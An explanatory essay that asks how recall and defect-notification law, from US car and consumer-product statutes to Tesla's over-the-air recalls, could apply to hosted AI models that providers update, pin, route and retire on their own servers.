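# Recall and defect notification for AI systems that are served rather than sold

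## How a recall works and how a served AI system differs

A recall is the legal process by which a maker reports a defect in its product, tells the people concerned and fixes the defect. Lawmakers designed it for goods such as cars and toys, which leave the maker's possession when someone buys them. Many AI systems stay with their provider, the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name. A chatbot runs on its provider's servers, a business sends requests to a model over a network, and a robotaxi may belong to the company that wrote its software. These are served AI systems, which people use while the provider keeps possession and control.

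In the United States, if a car's steering column may break, the manufacturer must notify the owner by first-class mail. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for car owners from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the letter must explain the hazard, how to get it corrected free of charge, when the remedy will be available, how long the work will take, and whom to contact if the owner has trouble getting it done. Suppose instead that a chatbot user gets bad advice from a faulty model on Monday, and the provider notices the fault that evening and replaces the model overnight. On Tuesday she sees the same page and the same product name. She got the repair faster than a car owner could hope to, and without having to travel for it, but she still has Monday's advice and nobody has written to tell her about the fault.

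### The steps of a recall

A recall starts when someone notices that separate failures have a common cause. Car owners complain to NHTSA by phone or online, and its staff compare the number and severity of complaints about a line of vehicles with how many the maker built and how long they have been on the road. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. Manufacturers also look for faults, and according to NHTSA they start most recalls before the agency gets involved. AI has no comparable central place to report flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and describes a fragmented field in which researchers often do not know where to report a flaw and those who receive reports rarely pass them on.

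Next, someone must decide whether the fault is a defect, meaning a fault that triggers a legal duty. The test varies by statute. For US cars, the problem must pose an unreasonable risk to safety and be one that may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. A steering component that suddenly breaks qualifies, but a dead radio does not. This test limits recalls to dangerous faults, and a manufacturer can challenge a recall order in federal court, where the agency has the burden of proof. A hosted model, one that runs on its provider's or a cloud company's servers, would meet the group condition almost automatically, since everyone on the same version uses the same model. The safety risk is harder to judge because the same question may get a sound answer one time and a bad one the next.

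A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the regulator, even if no owner has complained. The report creates a record of the defect outside the company, which the regulator can use to judge the repair.

The manufacturer then writes to owners, whose names it gets from state motor vehicle offices. Makers of tires and child seats use lists of buyers who registered, and may also have to advertise. The letter gets the car to the workshop, and it also helps the owner protect herself until the repair, which is why NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, a page of questions and answers, advises owners to follow any interim safety guidance from the manufacturer. A provider that repairs its own servers doesn't need to bring anyone in, but it still has reason to warn people so that they can protect themselves until the repair.

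When a car is recalled, the remedy is repair, replacement or refund. Withdrawal is a separate step that stops further supply, so taking unsold cars off the lot does nothing for the cars already on the road. For a hosted model, recall and withdrawal are nearly the same, because the provider supplies the model anew with every answer, and stopping supply also stops its use.

Finally, NHTSA monitors how many of the recalled vehicles get the repair and whether the repair is adequate. If the facts point to a problem, it can investigate the recall itself through a "recall query", which may lead to a wider recall or a different remedy. For a hosted model, a fix immediately brings the completion rate to 100 percent only if there is a single copy, and often there are many.

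### Three forms of service

The chain is short in a consumer app because the provider deals directly with the user, usually through an account, and could show them a message at the next login. It cannot do this for people who use the app without an account, or for an affected person, meaning someone harmed or judged by the system who may not be its owner, customer or user. If a parent asks a chatbot about a child's medicine, the child is the affected person.

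The chain grows longer when businesses reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to it. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, use the phrase "model-as-a-service" for companies that host models and let others use them, such as online stores, hotels and banks that build customer-service chatbots on a rented model. A cloud company may also resell access to the model. Suppose a bank rents a model through a cloud company and its staff use it to screen loan applications. The bank is then a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, often on other people. Its loan officers are the users, and the applicants are the affected persons. Each party tends to know only its neighbours in the chain. For example, Microsoft emails the owners of subscriptions that use a model on its cloud when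 that model nears retirement. The applicant is two links further on and may not know that a model was involved.

In a company-operated fleet, the company that makes or controls the software also owns and runs the vehicles or robots. A recall letter to the owner serves no purpose here, because the company would be writing to itself, but Waymo has still filed recalls for robotaxis it runs. Passengers change from trip to trip. Pedestrians and other drivers bear much of the risk and have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

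### How a provider changes a hosted model

The thing a user experiences as one chatbot is a stack of parts, and the provider can change each separately.

The bottom layer is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Changing them requires new training and the most testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's models were updated at that time. Engineers took a base model, trained it on good example answers, and then trained it further with reward signals that made highly rated answers more likely. The candidate went through test sets, hands-on trials by staff and safety evaluations, and then a small number of users tried it before everyone got it.

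System instructions are text that the provider puts before every conversation, and the provider can change them without training the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line the company added on 16 April 2026 to limit the length of replies in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, after wider testing found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. It had also lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, and on 26 March it had introduced a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It reversed those changes on 7 and 10 April. None of these changes altered the model's weights, and customers who called the model directly through the API were unaffected. The changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so even with full control of the system, Anthropic at first had trouble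 telling the complaints from ordinary variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

Filters are separate classifiers that inspect requests or answers and block some of them. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology filter so that far fewer harmless questions would trigger it. Routing decides which model answers. When a filter blocks a request to Fable, Anthropic by default reruns the request on another model, shows the user a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. When OpenAI began testing routing for sensitive conversations in ChatGPT, the product's head, Nick Turley, said that it worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who did not ask would not learn which model had answered.

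A provider can also release a version in stages. OpenAI began the July 2026 rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol with paying subscribers, so two people on ChatGPT in the same hour could be using different models. If a release goes wrong, the provider can roll it back to an earlier version. OpenAI did this with a GPT-4o update in April 2025, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine providers on what they disclose about changes after release. Eight keep public release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them. Seven of the nine also run a consumer chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated version it serves there. A single rater did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, so the results measure what a customer or regulator could find out, not what the companies record internally.

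### Pinned versions and copies that a fix may miss

Businesses that build on a model do not want it to change unexpectedly, so providers offer dated versions. A customer that writes "gpt-5-2025-08-07" into its software has pinned that version and keeps getting it. An alias points to whichever version is current. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved its "chat-latest" alias to a newer model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months under the name "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

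According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights behind an existing model name and releases improved versions under new names. The router, safety filters and sampling code around the model can still change. Who gets a fix therefore depends on where the fault is. A repair to a shared filter can reach all customers, including those who pinned a model version for stability. If the fault is in the weights, the repair arrives as a new version, and pinned customers stay on the faulty one until they switch or the provider shuts it down.

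An old model version can stay in service for a long time. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 runs until 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its date. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, lets customers choose whether a standard deployment moves to each new default version, moves only when its current version expires, or never moves and stops working when that version expires. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model at shorter notice in an emergency, when the model has security or compliance problems. Both companies' terms therefore allow them to force customers off a faulty version, and the companies decide when to do so.

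Customised versions are harder still. A customer that fine-tunes a model trains it further on its own data and ends up with different weights, so repairing the original does not repair the customer's version. Fine-tuned versions can also remain in service after the original is retired. Microsoft retired the ordinary 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o on its standard regional service on 31 March 2026, but customers' fine-tuned versions can run there until 1 October 2027. OpenAI will switch off the same model, including fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027.

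Copies of a model on other companies' clouds also have their own schedules. AWS's *Model lifecycle* warns that retirement dates on Amazon's Bedrock service may differ from the provider's and that customers must migrate themselves. For at least one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, however, Amazon has adopted OpenAI's terms, including the safety exception. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September, a gap that Abraham and Bucknall put at 143 days. Repairs can also take longer to reach other clouds. Anthropic corrected a routing fault on 4 September 2025, but the correction was not complete on Google's cloud until 16 September and on Amazon's until 18 September, according to a timeline by FAUN.dev, a site for software developers.

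### What a fix on the server cures

Suppose a hosted model sometimes miscounts the days in a period that runs past the end of a month. It gets 1,000 such questions a day and answers 4 percent of them, or 40, wrongly. The provider finds the fault after ten days, when the model has given 400 wrong answers, and replaces the default version that night.

The repair reaches future outputs at different times. Of the 1,000 daily questions, 700 go to the default version, so 28 wrong answers a day stop at once. Another 200 come from businesses that pinned the old version and take 60 days to move, during which they get 8 wrong answers a day, or 480 in all. The last 100 go to a copy on another cloud, which gives 56 more wrong answers before it gets the repair two weeks later. The repair was far from complete, since the model gives 536 wrong answers after the fix, against 400 before it. It was still well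 worth making, because without it there would have been 2,400 over the same 60 days.

The 400 answers already given are a different matter, because replacing the model does nothing to them.

| What became of the wrong answer | Number | What could still put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The reader ignored or corrected it | 250 | Nothing needed |
| Someone relied on it for a deadline | 90 | A prompt warning, for the 60 whose deadline has not yet passed |
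| A programmer shipped code that miscounts in the same way | 40 | A warning to the programmer, then corrected code |
| An office refused an application as late | 20 | The office reopens the case |

A message sent within days would help 60 of the people with deadlines, but one sent three months later might help none. The provider could send such a message if it keeps past conversations and can search them for the fault. The 40 programs will keep miscounting on other people's computers regardless of what the provider changes on its server. Only the office knows the names of the 20 refused applicants, and it will not look for them unless someone tells it about the fault.

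Providers sometimes address past outputs. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, processed images. It recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations and retry the affected workflows. This is close to a recall notice in substance, but it appeared in a changelog for developers, and customers had to work out for themselves which of their jobs the bug had affected and whether to tell anyone downstream.

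Repairing a recalled car removes its defect, though it does not undo a crash. When a provider fixes a served model, other people still have the wrong answers it already gave. In that respect, the answers are more like sold goods than the model is. The law has to settle who decides that a fault in a served system is a defect, whom the provider must tell, what it owes them beyond a working model, and who checks that the repair reached every copy. Congress began answering those questions for cars in 1966.

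## Recall laws for goods that are sold, 1966 to 2015

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required carmakers to tell buyers about safety defects, but not to pay for repairs. Congress made free repairs mandatory in 1974. It passed a separate law for household goods in 1972. Both laws, though much amended, are still in force and are the main US recall laws outside food, medicines and medical devices.

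### Cars

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* (title 49, section 30118), a car recall usually begins with a decision by the manufacturer. Once it learns that a vehicle has a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety, it must notify the Secretary of Transportation, who acts through NHTSA, and then the owners, purchasers and dealers. It has the same duties if a vehicle breaches a federal safety standard. Under NHTSA's regulations, in 49 CFR Part 573, the manufacturer must file a report within five working days of its decision. This Part 573 report identifies the vehicles, estimates how many have the defect, recounts the events that led to the decision and describes the planned remedy.

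NHTSA can order a recall even if the manufacturer puts off deciding whether a defect exists. It must first make an initial decision that there is a defect, publish that decision and hear the manufacturer's objections. A manufacturer that considers a defect inconsequential to safety can ask for an exemption, which NHTSA must grant if it agrees.

Under 49 CFR Part 577, the manufacturer normally sends the letters to registered owners within 60 days of the report. If it cannot reasonably find an owner's name and address, the U.S. Code requires it to write to the most recent purchaser it knows of. It must also notify the dealers who received the vehicles. If too few vehicles are brought in, NHTSA can order a second mailing, and then further steps to locate owners. It can also require public notice, after considering the danger and weighing the cost of the notice against the number of additional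 owners it might reach. In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to add electronic notice, such as email, to its rules.

The manufacturer chooses between repair, replacement and refund, and the U.S. Code lets it deduct depreciation from a refund. If it chooses repair, it must fix the car adequately within a reasonable time, normally no more than 60 days after the owner brings the car in. Otherwise, it must replace the car or refund the price. The manufacturer does not have to provide a free remedy if the first purchaser bought the car more than 15 years before the recall.

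The manufacturer must also have a plan to reimburse owners who paid for the repair themselves shortly before the recall. These provisions don't otherwise compensate anyone for what a defect has already done, so an injured driver has to sue.

### Household goods and toys

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Section 15 of the Act (15 U.S.C. § 2064) requires distributors and retailers, as well as manufacturers, to report. This duty also depends less on what the company decides, because a firm must report once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, contains a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A substantial product hazard is a substantial risk of injury to the public, which depends partly on the number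 of defective units and the severity of the risk.

The firm must report "immediately", which the Commission's regulations define as within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. A firm that is unsure whether it has to report may normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The Commission relies heavily on these reports because it is small. Its budget request for 2026 covered 459 full-time staff, down from about 545 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*.

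Firms agree to most recalls voluntarily. If one refuses, the Commission can hold a hearing and order it to stop distribution, give public notice, and write to every person it knows the product "was delivered or sold" to. The Commission can also order repair, replacement or a refund. The firm chose among these remedies until 2008, and the Commission has chosen since then. When the Commission judges whether a firm's plan is working, it must consider whether the repair changes what the product is meant to do. That could matter if a software fix makes a device safe by disabling the feature people bought it for.

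### Could a chatbot be a consumer product?

The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains that the CPSC's powers under the Act depend largely on the definition of "consumer product". The U.S. Congress's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines the term as "any article, or component part thereof" produced or distributed either for sale to a consumer or for a consumer's personal use, consumption or enjoyment, whether at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". The definition excludes motor vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and several other classes of product because other laws cover them.

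The second half of that definition requires no sale, so being free would not by itself exclude a chatbot. Congress also included travelling amusement rides, though not rides permanently fixed to a site. Consumers use these rides, like served AI systems, while someone else keeps control of them. An employee of the owner normally operates the ride, and the riders have not bought it and could not bring it in for repair.

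The word "article" is the obstacle to applying the 1972 Act to a chatbot. The Act does not define the word, but it ordinarily means a physical thing. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court gave "articles" that meaning in a trade statute and held that it did not cover digital files sent from abroad. The ruling does not bind anyone interpreting the Act, but a court would probably consider it.

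In an older case about household wiring, *CPSC v. Anaconda* (1979), another appeals court doubted that Congress had meant the 1972 Act to let the agency regulate wiring or plumbing systems. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Navigating the Definition of Consumer Product* (2019) infers from the case that the Act covers distinct articles in commerce. If an article works only as part of an integrated system, a company can argue that the system is not a consumer product. A hosted model depends on servers, a network and the user's device, so its provider could make the same argument.

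Software inside a physical product is an easier case, because the definition includes component parts. CPSC staff treated software as a component in two reports, neither of which the Commission reviewed or accepted. CPSC's *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety* (2019) states that the Internet of Things, the networking of everyday devices, "is not a consumer product" but a technology that connects products. The staff worried about products that become dangerous after purchase, such as a gas range whose software update disables its temperature limit. They also picked shared e-scooters, which riders use without buying, as possible case studies for research on software revisions.

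In CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), staff wrote that no statute authorised the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but that its authority covered consumer products with AI built into them.

The agency's acting chairman narrowed this further in a speech to the toy industry, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Feldman, 2026). He said that the CPSC "is not a content regulator" and deals only with physical injury, and he excluded physical harm that does not result from "a product's physical characteristics or operation". A month earlier, three senators had asked the agency to protect children from AI in toys, in a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. Feldman replied to such concerns that the agency had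 no evidence of AI in toys injuring a child, and reminded manufacturers that they must report any harm under section 15.

Together, these statements make it unlikely that the Act covers a standalone chatbot. If a talking toy overheats because its software runs the battery too hard, the toymaker has to report it. If the same toy tells a child to swallow a battery, the injury is physical, but on Feldman's view it probably comes from content. For the Act to cover a website chatbot that gave the same advice, the chatbot would also have to count as an article. In any case, the Act would not help the 20 people whose applications an office wrongly refused in the earlier example of the model that miscounts days, because it defines risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness.

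If the toy in the example sends each question to a hosted model, the model might count as a component part, and its provider might then be a manufacturer with its own duty to report. The definition allows that reading, but one could argue that a model that never leaves the provider's servers is a service the toymaker buys.

### Which words assume a sale

Under the two statutes, a duty to report can arise without a sale, but most of the provisions on notification letters and remedies are written for cases with a buyer or an object that somebody can hand over.

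| Provision | Wording or rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker's duty to report | The maker "learns the vehicle or equipment contains a defect" | A physical vehicle, but no sale |
| Letters about cars | To the registered owner, or else the latest known purchaser | An owner or purchaser |
| Free remedy for cars | When someone has "presented" the vehicle | A physical unit that someone brings in |
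| Refund, both statutes | "Purchase price" | A sale |
| 15-year limit for cars | Runs from the "first purchaser" | A sale |
| Consumer product, first half of the definition | An article "for sale to a consumer" | An article and a sale |
| Consumer product, second half | An article for "personal use, consumption or enjoyment" | An article, but no sale |
| Duty to report to the CPSC | A product "distributed in commerce" | Supply, which need not be a sale |
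| CPSC mailed notice | To those to whom the product "was delivered or sold" | Delivery or a sale |
| CPSC public notice | Websites and, where needed, radio and television | No known buyer |
| Contents of CPSC recall notices | Model number, photograph, number of units, dates of manufacture and sale | Physical units, though the Commission can waive items |

If Congress wanted to extend these laws to hosted models, it could keep much of their wording on reporting. It would have to rewrite the remedies, since a free service has no purchase price to refund and the user has no product to bring in for repair.

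### Rental cars

Recall law had trouble reaching people who used a product without owning it long before AI. Car recall letters go to the owner, which for a rental car is a company that may never drive it. In 2004 the sisters Raechel and Jacqueline Houck died in California when their rented Chrysler PT Cruiser caught fire and crashed. The car was under recall for a fault that could cause a fire, but the rental company had not repaired it. The law did not stop the company from renting out the car or require anyone to tell the sisters about the recall.

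In 1991, Congress required a lessor that receives a recall letter to send a copy to the lessee if the lease lasts at least four months and the lessor has leased at least five vehicles in the past year. Forwarding letters would work poorly for weekend rentals, since a customer might return the car before the letter arrived. The Raechel and Jacqueline Houck Safe Rental Car Act of 2015 therefore bans rental companies from renting out a recalled car until they have had it repaired.

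Under the U.S. Code's definitions, the Act applies to rental companies that use a fleet averaging 35 or more covered rental vehicles during the year. A covered rental vehicle has a gross weight rating of 10,000 pounds or less, belongs to such a fleet, and is rented without a driver for an initial term of less than four months. The company must stop renting a recalled vehicle as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of receiving the manufacturer's notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles.

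If the permanent repair is not yet available, but the manufacturer's notice describes a temporary alteration that removes the danger, the rental company may make that alteration and keep renting the car. Once the permanent repair is available, the company must stop renting the car until it has been repaired. Dealers face a similar ban on selling recalled new cars, but federal law still lets them sell recalled used cars unrepaired.

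This is much closer to what a served AI system needs. The duty falls on the company that controls the car, and the customer is protected without having to read a letter or visit a workshop. But the Act is still written for a manufacturer and a fleet owner that are different companies, because the 24 hours start when the owner receives the manufacturer's notice. It also doesn't require anyone to contact a customer who is already driving a recalled car.

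The words "without a driver" originally separated ordinary rentals from taxis and chauffeured cars. A robotaxi also has no human driver, but its passengers buy a trip rather than rent the vehicle, so the Act probably does not apply to it.

### Airworthiness directives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance, and the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Under 14 CFR Part 39, a directive is a regulation that may require an inspection, a repair or a limit on use. Anyone who operates an aircraft that does not comply breaks the law, whether they bought, leased or built it, and each flight is a separate violation.

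A car recall requires the manufacturer to offer a repair, but US federal law lets the owner ignore the notice and keep driving. Airlines must make the fixes that regulators order. In November 2025, European and US regulators ordered airlines to deal with a fault in a flight-control computer on Airbus A320-family jets before flying them again. The fault affected roughly 6,000 aircraft worldwide, most of which needed to go back to an earlier version of the software. Airlines did most of the work within a few days.

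A rule of this kind for AI would bind whoever runs the model. Amazon, for example, would have to fix its own copy of another company's model by the regulator's date, regardless of any retirement schedule Amazon had published. The rule would do less for people who had already relied on a wrong answer, because it would be modeled on airworthiness directives, which concern the safety of future flights.

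### How many recalled products get repaired

Since 2021, carmakers have had to report on each recall for eight quarters and then once a year for three more years. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* defines the completion rate as the percentage of affected vehicles or equipment that have been repaired. In practice, NHTSA also counts vehicles that were inspected and needed no repair, and vehicles returned to inventory. Its studies use the rate from the fifth quarterly report because some manufacturers report for longer than others. NHTSA (2025) used that cut-off for recalls from 2010 to 2022.

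According to NHTSA, 60 percent of the vehicles that major makers of cars and light trucks recalled between 2014 and 2018 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter. *Recall Repairs*, by Recall Masters, a company that sells recall services to the car industry, used NHTSA data to follow up the recalls announced in 2021. By March 2025 owners had brought in 17.8 million of the 27.6 million vehicles, or 64.4 percent. More time seems to add little, but the two figures cover different years and different sets of vehicles, so they don't measure the effect of the extra time.

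Completion rates also vary widely around the average. In NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, which gives each recall's rate after eight quarters, one recall reached 10.4 percent and another reached 100 percent. The list covers all types of vehicle, so it includes both small recalls of heavy trucks and very large recalls of family cars.

The figures for consumer goods are older and much worse. At a workshop in July 2017, the CPSC reported that about 65 percent of recalled units had been corrected overall, but only about 6 percent of those in consumers' hands. These rates were based on companies' own progress reports. The overall rate was higher because it included units still held by manufacturers, distributors and shops, which know what they have in stock. The 6 percent probably understates how many people protected themselves, since people who throw away a cheap toaster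 seldom tell the manufacturer.

Completion rates do not show whether owners missed the notice or ignored it, and some owners wait because parts are not available. But the rates are higher for stock in shops than for goods in homes, which suggests that the main difficulty was finding owners and getting them to act. Rates are also higher for cars, partly because states register them. Much of the vehicle statute deals with the same difficulty, for example by using state records and providing for a second mailing.

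In a 2019 report, CPSC staff expected connected products to make recalls easier, because a manufacturer could notify owners directly and send the repair to the product automatically. They also warned that a company could correct a defective product over the internet without telling the public, the people affected or the agency. A commenter at the agency's hearing worried instead that companies might issue a recall notice every time they patched a security bug. Some carmakers could already repair a car remotely in the owner's garage, so they too had to choose whether to announce such repairs.

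## Repairs by software update in cars and medical devices, 2012 to 2026

Tesla's Model S, which went on sale in 2012, had a cellular connection that let the company send it new software. With such over-the-air updates, a manufacturer no longer has to persuade owners to visit a workshop.

In January 2014, NHTSA announced a recall of 29,222 Tesla Model S cars because their charging equipment could overheat. Tesla had already sent the cars software that cut the charging current when the power supply fluctuated. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, complained on Twitter that the word "recall" needed to be recalled, but NHTSA still treated the repair as a recall. Under the vehicle recall statute, a manufacturer must report a safety defect even if it is easy to repair.

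### The 2021 letter to Tesla

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Tesla cars that had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside while using Autopilot, a system that steers and maintains distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. In late September, with the investigation still open, Tesla sent some cars a software update without filing a recall. The update detected flashing emergency lights in low light, alerted the driver and changed the car's speed.

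In a letter dated 12 October, NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla that manufacturers must report a safety defect within five working days of when they knew, or should have known, about it. NHTSA added that a company must also file a recall notice on time if it sends out a remote update to reduce the danger from a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk" to safety.

This rule does not cover every bug fix, and NHTSA did not assert that the emergency-light update met the test. It asked Tesla whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons. It also asked how each crash under investigation would have gone with the update running. If the update would have prevented crashes, it would be hard for Tesla to argue that the update had nothing to do with a safety risk. Tesla had until 1 November to reply, and faced penalties of up to $22,992 a day if it did not.

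Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called this sort of repair a "stealth recall" in an Associated Press story carried by TTNews, *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*. Later that month Tesla did file a recall for a different software fault. A test release of its Full Self-Driving software had caused false collision warnings and sudden braking in some of the 11,704 recalled cars. Tesla rolled the release back within about a day and then sent out a corrected version. All but 17 of the cars had the correction by the time Tesla filed, so the recall mainly put the fault on the public record.

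### The 2023 recalls and the query into Autopilot

In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA said could drive through a stop sign without fully stopping or go straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall, and delivered the fix in an over-the-air software update. Musk wrote that calling such an update a "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong".

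The Autopilot recall that December was much larger and grew out of the 2021 investigation. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed that investigation, analyzed 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data, the other driver being at fault or Autopilot being off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. At least 13 crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system were fatal.

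NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's capable steering and easy activation encouraged drivers to trust it, while its warnings and controls did too little to keep them attentive. It did not find that one component had failed. Tesla accepted in its defect report that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although, according to Electrek (2024), it said in the same filing that it did not agree with the agency's findings. NHTSA's broad idea of a defect includes misuse that the manufacturer could foresee, even when the software works as designed.

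NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a later letter to Tesla, lists five parts of the company's remedy. Tesla made the attention warning larger and moved it higher on the screen in two models. It also monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on, and was stricter with them when they approached traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. The fifth part let drivers activate Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this change, if drivers took over the steering by accident, the whole system switched off and the car slowed noticeably, whereas before it could keep holding its speed with nobody steering.

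On 25 April 2024, four months after Tesla filed the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query into the remedy. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons. NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update, and they fell into the same three groups as before. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. Owners of the recalled cars also had to turn on the one-pull setting in a menu, and could turn it off while driving.

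The 20 crashes do not show that the remedy failed, because NHTSA did not say how far the updated cars had driven, so nobody could tell whether crashes had become rarer. The agency asked Tesla for the mileage with and without the update, and for the dates on which each car received and installed it. Fortune (2024) quoted Koopman as saying that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

NHTSA also raised two concerns that would rarely come up with a mechanical repair. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the remedy's extra driver monitoring after releasing it. It had also sent out separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why these weren't part of the recall. A manufacturer can weaken a software remedy later without the owner noticing, and a regulator that checks only whether cars installed the update would miss the change.

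The query still appears to be open in December 2026, more than two and a half years later. NHTSA closed at least three other Tesla investigations between April and July 2026.

### Which updates need a recall

Two of those closures show how the agency treats updates when a problem falls short of its test for a recall. The first concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners call their parked car to them by phone. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that all the incidents involved minor property damage and that Tesla had released six relevant updates. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) says that these improved the detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, among other things. NHTSA did not require a recall because the incidents were rare and mild. The second investigation, closed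 in July, concerned unexpected braking in 695,000 cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard.

The third case involved a recall, but it came long after the repair began. Electrical faults could cut the power steering in about 376,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2023 model year. Quartz (2026) reports that Tesla recalled them in early 2025 and fixed the problem with remote software. Tesla had begun sending out that software in October 2023, according to *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻. NHTSA closed its investigation after complaints fell.

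| Tesla software update | First sent to cars | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of emergency lights | September 2021 | None when NHTSA wrote in October 2021 |
| Warnings and controls for Autopilot | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Power steering | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| Six updates to Smart Summon | By April 2026 | None, and NHTSA closed the case |

Tesla's recall came sixteen months after the steering update. This does not prove that Tesla broke the five-day rule, because the five days begin only when the manufacturer knows, or should know, that it has a safety defect. When the deadline falls therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's own view of the problem. A company that wants a mechanical fault repaired has to tell owners something, but one that can repair cars remotely can put off deciding whether there was a defect until long after the repair.

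In March 2026, NHTSA advanced another investigation to a later stage. It concerns whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects when glare, dust or fog obscures its cameras' view. Tesla is already updating the software that detects poor visibility, and NHTSA (2026) planned to examine how well the new version works, how many cars have it and which cars can run it. An update that costs almost nothing to deliver can still leave some owners without a fix if their cars' hardware is too old to run it.

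### Is "recall" the wrong word?

Musk has a point about the word "recall", which most people take to mean that they must return something. Many owners of connected cars learn of a recall after the repair has already been installed. When a letter arrives two months later and requires no action, they learn to ignore the next one, which may be about a car that can catch fire. The word also covers both a dangerous steering column and a warning that needs larger type. Recall counts are misleading too, because a company that finds and repairs many small faults can look worse than one that leaves them alone.

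Owners sometimes hear of a recall before their cars are fixed. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla began notifying owners of the Autopilot recall on 10 February 2024, and at the end of March 209,254 of the 2,031,220 cars still lacked the remedy. By the fifth quarterly report, 98.4 percent of the cars had been repaired, compared with 60 percent for major carmakers' recalls from 2014 to 2018. By the end of 2025 the rate was 98.8 percent, with 23,728 cars still unrepaired. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) covers a Tesla update that detects an unlatched hood, and reports that 99.3 percent of 1.85 million cars had been repaired after eight quarters.

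These high completion rates show that remote repair is the better way to deliver a fix. They do not show that the fix works, since NHTSA was already doubting the Autopilot remedy when about nine in ten cars had it. Owners also had a reason to read the notice, because they had to turn on one part of the remedy themselves.

Musk's objection is therefore a good argument for a different word, and perhaps for shorter notices when the owner has nothing to do, but a poor argument against the recall process. If Congress renamed recalls "safety repairs", manufacturers would still have to report defects by a deadline, the public could still look them up, and NHTSA could still test the repairs. Without a filing in December 2023, NHTSA would have had no stated defect or promised remedy against which to judge Tesla's later changes.

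### Corrections and removals of medical devices

Medical-device law already has a separate word, "correction", for a repair that leaves the product where it is. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required manufacturers to report corrections as well as removals to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA set out the procedure in *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* (1997), the rule that created 21 CFR Part 806.

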